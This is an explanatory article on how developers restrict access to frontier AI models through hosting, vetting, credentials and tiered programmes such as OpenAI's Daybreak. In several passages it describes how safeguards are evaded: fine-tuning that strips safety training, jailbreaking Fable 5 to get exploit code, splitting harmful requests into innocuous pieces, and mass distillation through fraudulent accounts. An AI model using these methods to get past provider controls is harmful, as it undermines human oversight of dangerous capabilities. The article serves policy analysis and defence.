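# Restricted access to frontier AI models and the problem of stolen credentials

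## Hosted models, accounts and credentials

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and their developers do not offer all of them to everyone. Some models are open only to people and organisations that the developer has approved. Others are open to the public but refuse fewer requests from approved users. To restrict access in these ways, a developer has to find out who a user is, decide what that user may do, and issue a credential, such as a password, key or token, by which its computers will recognise the user next time. Anyone who steals a credential can get the same access without being approved.

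### Two ways to offer a model

A large language model is a file of numbers, called parameters or weights, plus the software that runs them. If the developer publishes the file, anyone can download the model and run it on their own hardware, and it is called an open-weight model. A hosted model stays on computers that the developer or a cloud company controls, and users send it requests over the internet. People usually reach a hosted model through a website or app, while programs reach it through an API (application programming interface), a fixed format for sending requests and receiving answers.

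A developer can treat one user differently from another only when the model is hosted, because every request then passes through the provider's machines. Toh and Jain (2026) write in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that a host can monitor usage, cap it, detect unusual activity, cut off a user, improve the safeguards and withdraw the model. The developer can do none of this on a downloaded copy. Their position paper argues for restricting frontier models, but this part of it is hardly in dispute. On August 6, 2026, for example, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, updated the biology filter on two models that were already in use. The change took effect first on Anthropic's own services, with the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds to follow.

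A developer can train an open-weight model to refuse harmful requests before publishing it, but others may be able to remove that training afterwards. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. Their review also cites Zhan and colleagues, who removed protections from a closed model through the retraining service its provider sold. The provider of a hosted model, however, can notice such an attack and end the attacker's access. Toh and Jain also acknowledge that open weights allow private use on one's own machines, independent auditing and reproducible research, and reduce dependence on a few companies.

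### From staged release to structured access

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but held back the larger versions. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that the company feared people would use them to produce fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abuse on social media. OpenAI published a version with 124 million parameters that month, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. The gaps gave OpenAI time to look for misuse, of which it found little, and gave others time to prepare. They could not give OpenAI lasting control, because by the time of the full release students had independently replicated GPT-2 and one group had published a similar model.

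In that episode, OpenAI gave its four outside research partners the model itself under a legal agreement, a "secure sampling interface" to the larger versions, or both. A partner with only the interface could generate text with the model without having a copy of it.

In 2020, OpenAI offered models from the GPT-3 family only through an API, in a private trial for customers it had approved, and reviewed each customer's application before it could go live (OpenAI, 2020). The company gave three reasons: selling access would pay for research; the models were too large for most organisations to run themselves; and a provider can adjust access through an API if harmful uses turn up, which it cannot do with a published model. OpenAI listed the commercial reason first, so the early API was not purely a safety measure.

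*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) named the practice and proposed a theory of it. Structured access is a controlled interaction between a user and an AI system, designed to prevent the user from putting the system to harmful use or getting around the restrictions by modifying or copying it. Shevlane treats a model as both information that people can copy and a tool that people can use, so a developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information. He argues that sharing only part of the information works badly, because any amount that enables good uses also enables harmful ones. He cites DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers, worried about offensive output, published without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The chatbot produced nothing unless users found a substitute for the missing code, which gave them the complete system.

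GPT-2 does not meet this definition. Shevlane classes it as "selective disclosure" because OpenAI chose which files to publish and when, and anyone who had a file could alter it. He gives GPT-3 as an early example of structured access. He also answers the objection that structured access concentrates power in the hands of developers, saying that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for who gets access to what.

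Hosting protects a model only while its weights stay on the provider's servers. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Irene Solaiman, 2023) reports that Stability AI first released its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model in 2022, planning to release the weights later, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. Stolen weights are worse for the developer than a stolen credential because they give the thief a private copy of the model. Someone using a stolen credential still has to send requests to the provider, which can log them and, if someone notices the theft, slow them down or cut them off.

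The idea is now standard among developers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), distinguishes protections trained into a model from those placed around it. The second group includes restricting dangerous capabilities to vetted users and uses. The trusted-access programmes of 2026 put that restriction into practice.

### The path of one request

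Suppose a small software company has a program that sends each new piece of its code to a hosted Claude model and asks whether the code contains a security flaw. Each request names the model, contains the code and the question, and has the company's API key attached. The request can fail at six points before the company receives a complete answer. The points below follow a logical order, but a provider may run the checks in another order or several at once.

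1. The account. The provider can decline to open an account for the company, or can close it later. An account in good standing may still run into a problem with money or volume: Anthropic's *Claude API errors* lists one error for a billing fault and others for exceeding a rate limit or a spending cap.
2. The key. Anthropic rejects a key that is malformed, expired or revoked.
3. The permission. A valid key may not cover the thing requested. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI requires customers to configure a project and a list of permitted network addresses before they send any requests.
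4. The input filter. An automatic classifier, a program trained to sort text into categories, can stop the request before the model has produced a word. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* names cyber harm and biological harm among the categories, and warns that benign security work can trigger the first. The software company, with its honest question about its own code, could well be stopped here.
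5. The model's own refusal. Developers train models to turn down certain requests. As Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains, such a refusal arrives as ordinary text, so the company's program would see what looks like a normal answer.
6. The output filter. A classifier also checks the answer while the model is producing it, and can cut it off partway. Anthropic tells customers to throw away the fragment.

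If one of the filters stops a request and the customer has turned on Anthropic's fallback option, the same request can go to another Claude model, sometimes a less capable one. The response includes the name of the model that produced it.

OpenAI's filters act on patterns of requests as well as on single ones. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a system, introduced with GPT-5, that sorts requests by risk. An organisation that repeatedly crosses the high thresholds gets errors and a warning by email. A business that builds a product on a model may have thousands of users behind a single account, so OpenAI lets it attach an identifier to each user. After a clear violation, OpenAI can block that user's identifier from its models, but the block works only if the business also has its own controls.

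The first three points concern who appears to be asking, and the last three concern the content of the request or the answer. The two groups are connected because a provider can relax the filters for an account it has vetted. A credential for a vetted account therefore allows more than a credential for an ordinary account, even when both give access to the same model.

### Three checks that are easy to confuse

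Restricted access depends on three checks, all of which a hotel also carries out. The first is identity verification, which establishes which real person (or, for an AI developer, which organisation) is behind an account. A hotel clerk does this by comparing a guest's passport with the guest's face and booking. The clerk then hands over a keycard. The second check, authentication, happens when the door lock reads that card, and the passport is not used again during the stay. The third, authorisation, determines what a recognised guest may do, such as whether the card opens room 412, the gym or the staff corridor.

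The standard definitions closely match the hotel example. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) contains the current authentication rules of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards for federal agencies. NIST's *Glossary* to these rules defines verification as confirming that applicants hold the real-life identity they claim, and authentication as proving that someone possesses and controls an authenticator that belongs to the account, such as a password or a security device. To authorise is to decide to grant access, which a computer typically does using its records of the account.

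The three checks also happen at different times. Identity verification usually happens once, when a customer applies, but many ordinary accounts require only an email address and a payment card, with no identity check. Authentication happens at every login and, for programs, with every request. Authorisation happens whenever the user asks for something specific, such as a restricted model.

NIST uses "credential" to mean the record that ties an identity to an authenticator. In security generally, and in most reporting on theft, the word has a broader meaning and covers anything that a system accepts as proof of the right to use an account.

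### Who holds which credential

Four kinds matter for access to AI models.

| Credential | Who or what holds it | What it does | When it stops working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password | A person | Logs the person in to a website or app | When someone changes it |
| Session token | The person's browser or app | Keeps the person logged in | At logout or after a time limit |
| API key | The customer's programs, and whoever set them up | Accompanies each request from a program | When it expires or someone revokes it |
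| Cloud service-account key | The customer's software | Identifies that software to a cloud provider | When it expires or someone revokes it |

A session token lets a user stay logged in without entering a password for every request. After a successful login, the service sends the browser this token, a temporary secret, usually in a cookie (a small piece of data that the browser stores and sends back). The service then accepts the token in place of a new login. NIST's *Session Management* requires such secrets to expire. It also describes access tokens, which let an application act on a person's behalf and may remain valid long after that person has left. NIST therefore forbids services from treating an access token alone as a sign that the person is present.

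An API key is a long secret string that commonly identifies an organisation or a project rather than a particular person. OpenAI distinguishes standard keys, for requests to models, from administrative keys, for managing an organisation's users, projects and other keys. OpenAI's *Admin API Keys* notes that the full value of a key appears only once, when the customer creates it. The customer then has to store it where its programs can read it, which may be on a server, in a configuration file or on several employees' laptops. Most API keys are bearer credentials, which work for anyone who presents them. OpenAI also offers short-lived access tokens, which programs can obtain instead of a permanent key.

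A service account belongs to a piece of software rather than a person, and its key works roughly like an employee's password. Such keys matter here because many businesses buy model access from the cloud company that already runs their other systems, and they authenticate with that company's credentials. When a business uses Claude through Anthropic's platform on Amazon Web Services (AWS), for instance, authentication may fail because of a problem with its AWS credentials, and it is billed through Amazon's marketplace. Each response carries two reference numbers, one for finding the request in Amazon's logs and one for Anthropic's support staff. The model's filters also apply when a cloud company hosts the model, and AWS publishes instructions for customers of Bedrock, its own model-hosting service, on how to retry after a refusal from Claude Fable 5.

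A cloud credential can therefore be worth more than its owner realises. A business may have created it years ago to store files or run a database, but if its permissions are broad enough, anyone who has it can also use an AI model at the business's expense.

Contractors may also hold credentials. A developer or customer may hire an outside firm for work that involves a model, and may open accounts for the firm's employees or give its software a key. The developer may have vetted the firm, or only the customer that hired it, but not the employees who use the accounts. When one of those employees changes jobs, the credential keeps working until someone who knows about the change remembers to revoke it.

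## Why developers limit who can use their most capable models

Developers mostly defend restricted access as a safety measure. Their argument depends on four claims:

1. The model lets an attacker do materially more than the attacker could do without it.
2. A filter that sees only text cannot reliably separate harmful requests from harmless ones.
3. Vetting separates likely attackers from legitimate users well enough.
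4. It is worth giving defenders the model first, even if attackers get something similar soon afterwards.

Restricting access makes sense only if all four claims hold. If the model added nothing, restricting it would be pointless, and if filters could detect a user's intent, a developer could give everyone the same filtered model. The evidence is strongest for computer security and much weaker for biology. A good deal of it comes from the companies that sell the models, which also have commercial and legal reasons to keep some customers out.

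### What a model adds for an attacker

The best independent measurement comes from the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests frontier models. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) describes tests in which models attacked a simulated corporate network. The attack takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control, and the institute estimates that people would need about 20 hours to complete it. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026 and released only to selected partners, was the first model to complete all 32 steps, doing so in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

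Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a later version of Mythos Preview finished the same network in six of ten attempts. Some of that rise could be luck, since ten attempts is a small sample. But the later version also solved a second simulated network, where the earlier one had got stuck, in three of ten attempts.

These networks were easier targets than most real ones. No defenders were watching them, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute had also given the model network access at the start. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended business systems once it has access, but that the tests could not show whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

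Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser, announced in *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker might use) found by an early version of Mythos Preview. Two versions earlier, work with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 such fixes. In a later breakdown, *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. These ratings do not support an earlier SecurityWeek article, *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities*, which noted that the official advisory credited Claude with only three vulnerabilities and took this as a sign that many of the others were minor. Mozilla explained that it groups the bugs it finds itself under a few entries, and that the three credited bugs came from separate, earlier work by Anthropic.

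A high rating means that ordinary behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger the flaw, not that anyone has built a working attack. Mozilla bases the rating on the kind of crash the bug causes. One bug is rarely enough to take over Firefox, because the browser runs each website in a closed-off process and an attacker has to chain several flaws to get out of it. The increase from 22 to 271 is also a poor comparison of the two models, because Mozilla improved its methods for steering them over the same months.

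According to Mozilla, an elite human researcher could have found every bug it saw from Mythos Preview. This suggests that the model makes scarce expertise more widely available rather than inventing new kinds of attack. A criminal group that could never have hired such researchers would therefore gain more from the model than a state intelligence service that already employs them, which would mainly work faster.

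OpenAI made a stronger claim in September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk on the company's scale. Because OpenAI was rating its own model, this carries less weight than an outside test.

Restricting the most capable models does not stop attackers from getting a lot of help from models that anyone can use. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a group that the company links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations. It used AI agents to monitor whether security products had detected its malware, and to rebuild the malware until they no longer did. All the cyber cases involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and none involved its two most capable lines, Fable and Mythos.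 Anthropic considers the speed and breadth that AI adds at every stage of an attack a bigger danger than the mass production of new exploits (code that makes use of a flaw). If that is right, restricting only the most capable models leaves much of the danger in place.

The absence of Mythos cases could mean that restriction worked, or that few people had the model and nobody had yet caught those who misused it.

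So "materially" has to mean beyond what an attacker can get elsewhere. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) uses roughly this test in its proposed scale for judging jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. A jailbreak scores low on "capability gain" if weaker, widely available models can do what it makes possible.

There is much less evidence about biology. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. A randomised trial by Hong and colleagues found no significant effect from AI assistance, which is some reason to doubt the larger claims, but it used models from mid-2025 and cannot rule out an effect from models a year newer.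 The case for restricting access to biological capabilities therefore rests more on how bad the worst outcome would be than on any demonstrated gain to an attacker.

### The same question from two people

A vaccine researcher might ask a model which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise, and so might someone who wants to alter a virus so that the immune system misses it. Wybitul (2025) uses this example in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* to argue that whether to answer depends on who is asking and why, which the text of the question does not show.

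A safety system that has only the text of a request will therefore make two kinds of error. It will refuse some legitimate users, which Wybitul calls over-refusal, and help some malicious ones, which he calls under-refusal. Attackers can exploit under-refusal by splitting an openly harmful request, which the model would refuse, into mundane questions that a researcher might ask, and then combining the answers. Making the model more resistant to jailbreaks does not prevent this, because the attacker never asks it anything it is supposed to refuse.

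Wybitul finds that none of the usual alternatives reliably distinguishes legitimate users from others. Developers can try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, but then legitimate users lose it too, and the removal often only hides the knowledge. They can also train the model to consider context, or add a filter, but the context comes from what the user types, and users can lie.

He proposes refusing grey-zone requests by default and allowing them for users who have proved their identity or qualifications. Experts would sort sensitive knowledge into categories by risk, and the provider would decide what check each category requires. In his sketch for biology, basic knowledge needs no check, gene-editing protocols need proof of identity, and the question about surface proteins needs a biosafety certificate. As the model produced each answer, the system would compare the answer's category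 with what the user had proved.

Wybitul estimates that even a crude version of the proposal, which required verification for every question about pathogens, would affect only 0.85% of queries. For comparison, he cites an existing filter that wrongly refuses about 0.5%. The 0.85% is a share of all users' queries, so a virologist might face the check far more often. The proposal is conceptual, and Wybitul does not claim to have tested it.

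In June 2026, Anthropic took a similar approach in computer security with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. It released Fable 5 to the public with strict filters, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5's filters block clearly harmful requests and ambiguous ones, such as a request to find security flaws. Anthropic also set them to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, a "safety margin" much larger than for any earlier model. The company accepted that the public model would often refuse harmless requests, and vetted partners could avoid many of these refusals.

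Providers can detect large-scale misuse by looking for patterns over weeks and across accounts, which are harder to fake than a cover story. Anthropic has caught large campaigns this way. This approach works less well against a careful person who asks a few dozen questions and leaves, and it usually works only after the model has answered some of them.

### How well vetting sorts people

Wybitul asserts that providers can make verification strict enough to deter the overwhelming majority of adversaries. He offers no data for this claim, which has the weakest evidence of the four. He says an identity check that costs less than $2 per user mainly leaves a record for investigators and discourages people who do not want their name on file. He would reserve professional certificates for the high-risk categories.

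Some evidence suggests that special access routes for the customers developers most want to serve attract fraud. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic reports that it tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because people setting up fraudulent accounts exploited those routes most often.

A good record in security research does not prove that an applicant is trustworthy. One of the extortionists in Anthropic's September 2026 account claimed that two of the companies they had broken into and extorted had also paid them legitimate rewards, of $2,000 and $5,000, for reporting security flaws. If the claim is true, this person could have included genuine proof of useful security research in an application for access.

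Vetting also covers the applicant, but someone else may end up using the access. In April 2026, people without approval gained access to Mythos Preview. Wybitul counts it as an advantage of his scheme that attackers "would need legitimate credentials rather than clever prompting", and it is one as long as legitimate credentials are hard to get.

Defenders of vetting can reply that it doesn't have to be perfect, and that how accurate it must be depends on the harm. Suppose 100 attackers apply to a programme and vetting stops 95 of them. If they plan online fraud or extortion, where the damage grows roughly with the number of attackers, vetting has prevented most of the damage. If they plan to engineer a pathogen, five people with the full model may be nearly as dangerous as 100. Vetting that is adequate for a restricted security model could therefore be inadequate for a restricted biology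 model.

### What a head start buys

Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak programme give selected defenders access that the public does not have. Such programmes are meant to let defenders find and fix flaws before attackers with similar models find them.

Mozilla makes an optimistic case that capable models could help defenders. Attackers have long had the advantage because they can spend months of expert effort looking for a single flaw, while defenders have to find them all. If a model makes every flaw easy to find, attackers gain much less from those months of effort. Mozilla adds that a program like Firefox has a finite number of flaws, so defenders could in principle find them all. Its release record suggests that the approach can work quickly. Firefox received about 20 to 30 security fixes a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026.

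Finding flaws is only part of the work. More than 100 people contributed code to the Firefox effort, and Mozilla already had testing systems to build on. Given the same list of 271 flaws, a volunteer project with two maintainers might be unable to act on it for a year.

A fix protects only the people who install it. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after releasing a fix, to protect users who are slow to update. According to Anthropic, opportunistic criminals race to attack systems whose owners have not yet installed a newly published fix. The head start therefore has to be long enough for defenders to find the flaw, repair it and get the repair onto people's machines.

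A less hopeful view starts from the AI Security Institute's observation that Mythos Preview kept improving as the institute let it process more text, up to the test's limit. Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, cites Drew Breunig's conclusion that security becomes a spending contest, in which defenders must pay more to find flaws than attackers will pay to exploit them. In such a contest, a head start gives defenders only a temporary, one-time advantage.

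Mozilla and Breunig disagree partly because they are considering different situations. The number of flaws in a fixed body of code may well be finite, and if it is, the side that searches first and thoroughly gains a lasting advantage. But programmers keep adding code, and Mozilla itself worries that AI-written software could become too complicated for people to understand. A head start therefore helps most with old, widely used software that changes slowly. Two of the Firefox bugs that Mozilla made public had been in the code for 15 and 20 years.

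The speed at which attackers' models improve also matters. In November 2025, the AI Security Institute estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, according to The Decoder's article *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. The article reports that the institute had cut its estimate to 4.7 months by February 2026, and that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that pace. The institute did not know whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

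### Copying a model through its answers

Developers also restrict access to stop competitors from copying their models. A competitor can copy a model without stealing its weights by sending it a very large number of requests and training another model on the answers. This technique is called distillation, and developers routinely use it on their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about using it on another company's model in violation of that company's terms.

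On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing so. It counted over 150,000 exchanges with Claude by DeepSeek, over 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and over 13 million by MiniMax, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in all. The requests focused on what Claude did best, such as writing code and using other software. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic attributed the campaigns to the companies using network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies.

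Individual requests looked harmless. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. The prompt looked suspicious only when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

Later accusations were larger. According to a news report carried by the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges to operators linked to Alibaba. In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies name six companies and describe copying as the core of the companies' development strategy. The advisory contains at least one careless error. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between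 late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The error does not refute the main accusation, but it is a reason to treat the details with some caution.

China has rejected the claims, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The article also notes that American companies have invested hundreds of billions of dollars and have an obvious interest in presenting a commercial problem as a national security issue. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* points out that others have accused the same companies of training on material without permission.

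Anthropic's security argument is that a copied model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so copying spreads dangerous capabilities without protection, and spreads them further if the copier publishes the weights. This can be true even though the company also stands to lose money. Copying also shortens the company's head start over competitors. According to the three agencies, Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, which had been on public sale only since June.

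Help Net Security reports in *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) that the agencies recommend stronger identity verification, among other measures. Limiting a model to a small approved group goes further. Copying a model requires a great many answers, and an unusual volume of requests is easy to spot among a few hundred known customers. Neither measure stops a company from buying records of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts, which Tom's Hardware says is already happening.

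### Nationality and the suspension of Claude Fable 5

Some restrictions depend on where a customer comes from. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, citing national security. In June 2026 the US government imposed its own nationality rule. As a result, nobody could use Claude Fable 5 for 18 days.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards so that it identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. When the government learned of this, it applied export controls to both models. From June 12, Anthropic had to keep them from all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time",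 the company switched off both models for everyone.

On June 26 the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a "fragile truce".

A jailbreak prompted the order, but the shutdown applied to everyone because Anthropic could not tell its users apart by nationality. An email address and a payment card do not establish citizenship. A company that already knew its users' citizenship could have kept the model running for Americans, though users might not have wanted to share that information.

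The jailbreak probably did not justify the response. Anthropic found that many less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The jailbreak therefore gave attackers very little that existing tools did not. Anthropic was defending its own product, but its results are specific enough for others to check.

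To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but admitted that the filter would also block a larger number of harmless coding requests. Users soon complained that Fable 5 was also refusing basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout* (2026). The article argues that if governments intervene, they should follow a predictable process, and that cutting off foreigners' access gives other countries a strong reason to build their own frontier models.

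### Capacity, liability and publicity

Running a large model takes a great deal of computing power, so a developer that is short of it has to ration use. When Fable 5 returned, most subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it for a few days and would then have to pay separately. Anthropic has also announced higher usage limits alongside a deal with SpaceX for more computing capacity, which suggests that a lack of capacity keeps the limits low. Restricting a model to a small group of approved customers also saves computing power, although it limits who may use the model rather than how much each person uses it. An outsider therefore cannot easily tell whether a developer restricted a launch out of caution, for lack of computing power, or both.

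Liability is harder to document as a motive. Wybitul lists it, with regulation and business priorities, among the factors that will determine how strictly a provider verifies its users. If someone uses a model to do serious damage, the developer would much prefer to be able to show that it had checked who the customer was and kept records. Liability is therefore a plausible motive, but this doesn't show that it decided any particular release.

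In the case of Mythos Preview, the motive critics raised most often was publicity, since calling a product too dangerous to sell also tells everyone how powerful it is. Ars Technica, in *Mozilla: Anthropic's Mythos found 271 zero-day vulnerabilities in Firefox 150* (2026), described a running debate over whether Anthropic was just building hype for a fairly normal improvement. The AI Security Institute, an outside body, tested the model and found a real step up, which counts against the strongest form of that suspicion. Mozilla's results also count against it, though Mozilla was an enthusiastic partner with early access. Neither set of results settles what Anthropic's motives were, because restricting a model can be good advertising even if the model is dangerous.

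### Open-weight models follow within months

In July 2026 the AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models trail the best models on cyber tasks by four to seven months. Once a comparable open-weight model exists, an attacker can use it without refusals or monitoring. Critics conclude that restricting access burdens legitimate users for the sake of a delay that hardly matters.

The institute's growth figures give a rough estimate of the capability gap this delay creates. If capability doubles every 4.7 months, a four-month lag leaves an open-weight model at a bit more than half the level of the best restricted model, and a seven-month lag leaves it at a little over a third. The gap could be larger, since the newest models improved faster than that trend. An attacker limited to open-weight models is at a real disadvantage, but by the time defenders have dealt with the flaws found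 by one generation of restricted models, the attacker will have a model capable of finding them.

Whether four to seven months is enough depends on who is defending. Mozilla started its work with frontier models in February 2026 and had shipped hundreds of fixes by the end of April. A hospital running old software from a defunct supplier may still be exposed years later. Restriction delays the problem for that hospital, which helps only if someone replaces the software in the meantime.

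The objection is strongest against plans to keep a capability out of circulation permanently, which the head-start argument doesn't require. The argument does imply that a restriction becomes less useful over time. A developer that keeps a model closed after open-weight models have caught up still imposes the burdens of restriction but gets almost none of the protection. It also implies that a stolen credential is most valuable early on, when it gives the thief a capability that no downloadable model yet has.

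### Defenders without access

Restriction can also hurt the people it is supposed to help. Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models and data for other developers, was breached in July 2026 and reportedly ran into refusals from AI models while responding. Responding to an intrusion involves examining malicious code and working out how the intruder got in, and filters can misclassify requests for help with this work as attacks. CISA, which helps protect US government networks, reportedly had no access to Mythos. If a national security agency can be excluded, a regional hospital or a small foreign bank has little chance of getting early access.

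Supporters of restriction can reasonably reply that when many people use the same software, they do not each need access to the model. The hundreds of millions of people who browse the web do not each need Mythos Preview, for example, because a browser maker with access can fix the browser for all its users. A developer that can admit only a few defenders should therefore start with those whose repairs reach the most people. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Anthropic did something like this with Mythos Preview, choosing companies that maintain critical infrastructure.

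Another reply is that defenders can already do a lot with publicly available models. Mozilla found serious bugs with them before it had Mythos Preview, and it urges every software project to start now. But attackers can do a lot with these models too. The more useful public models are, the less defenders lose by being excluded from restricted ones, and the less restriction achieves.

Neither reply helps an organisation in the middle of a breach. It needs a model that will look at malicious code within the hour, and it may never have applied for special access because it did not expect to need it. Wybitul suggests manual approval for legitimate researchers who cannot get the usual certificates, and a developer could offer something similar in emergencies. But a developer can do little checking in a few minutes, and an attacker can falsely claim to be the victim of a breach.

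## How access tiers work

A developer can vary three things between users: which models they can call, how many of their requests a model refuses, and which products or networks they can use to reach it. OpenAI's programme for security work varies all three. Customers need approval to call GPT-6 Cyber, a model trained to find and exploit software flaws. Ordinary customers can use GPT-6 Sol, a general-purpose model, but it refuses fewer security requests from approved customers. They get fewer refusals only in certain products. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI's *Daybreak Blue* listed the programme's basic tier as working through the company's Responses API but not its older Chat Completions API.

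A user can get past a public model's refusals by repeatedly rewording a request, but no wording will give an account permission to call a restricted model. Restricting access fails when the developer approves the wrong accounts, or when someone other than the approved person uses one.

### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI started its programme in early 2026 as Trusted Access for Cyber. By June it offered two levels of special access, both built on GPT-5.5. OpenAI recommended the general-purpose GPT-5.5, with adjusted safeguards, to most defenders. It reserved more specialised access for authorised offensive work such as penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points. Few partners had the specialised access. According to CyberMaterial, only about 30 could use the updated GPT-5.5-Cyber that OpenAI announced in June.

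OpenAI introduced the GPT-5.6 family of general-purpose models on June 26, starting with a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) explains that the US government had asked the company to limit access this way. OpenAI also told the government who the partners were, and it expected to open the models to everyone within weeks.

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many security workers faced high refusal rates across frontier models, as developers tried to equip defenders without also equipping criminals. On August 10, OpenAI reorganised its programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Daybreak is the company's name for all its security products, and its help pages still call the approval part "Trusted Access for Cyber".

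### What Blue and Red unlock

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) recommends the Blue tier as the starting point for most defenders, whose work includes reviewing code, analysing malware, responding to intrusions and checking that a fix works. The Red tier is for people who develop exploits or test systems by attacking them. At launch, Blue removed the automatic filters around GPT-5.6 Sol but left the refusals that OpenAI had trained into the model. Red added GPT-5.6 Cyber, a version of Sol that OpenAI had trained further, partly to make it refuse less.

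OpenAI measured the difference with a set of requests for advanced attack techniques, such as getting past a login check or combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% under Blue. Removing the filters made almost no difference for this kind of work because the model itself still refused nearly everything. GPT-5.6 Cyber completed 95.0%, up from 57.3% for GPT-5.5-Cyber. The test provides little evidence of how much Blue helps someone analysing malware, since it contained only advanced requests. It also measured whether a model would respond, not whether the response would work.

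One of OpenAI's sample prompts asks for a program that bypasses a Mac's protections and reads a browser's stored cookies, which often contain session tokens. GPT-5.6 Cyber complied, and the other models in the comparison refused, including GPT-5.6 Sol under Blue. A tester might need such a program to show a client what an intruder could take, but a thief who gained Red access could use one to steal more credentials.

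GPT-5.6 Cyber was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits, but worse on a test of finding flaws and writing them up, apparently because its reports were sometimes too short. On a harder exploit-writing test, Sol under Blue did best within the standard step limit. Much of what Red customers gained in August was a model that would attempt the work.

OpenAI has released many models since then, and the tiers apply to them differently. Each model's name combines a generation number with a type. In the GPT-5.6 generation, for example, Sol was the flagship, Terra a cheaper model and Luna the fastest and cheapest. Astra is the flagship of GPT-6. At the end of November 2026, OpenAI described the arrangement as follows.

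| Model | Without approval | With Blue | With Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, with one exception | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
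| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

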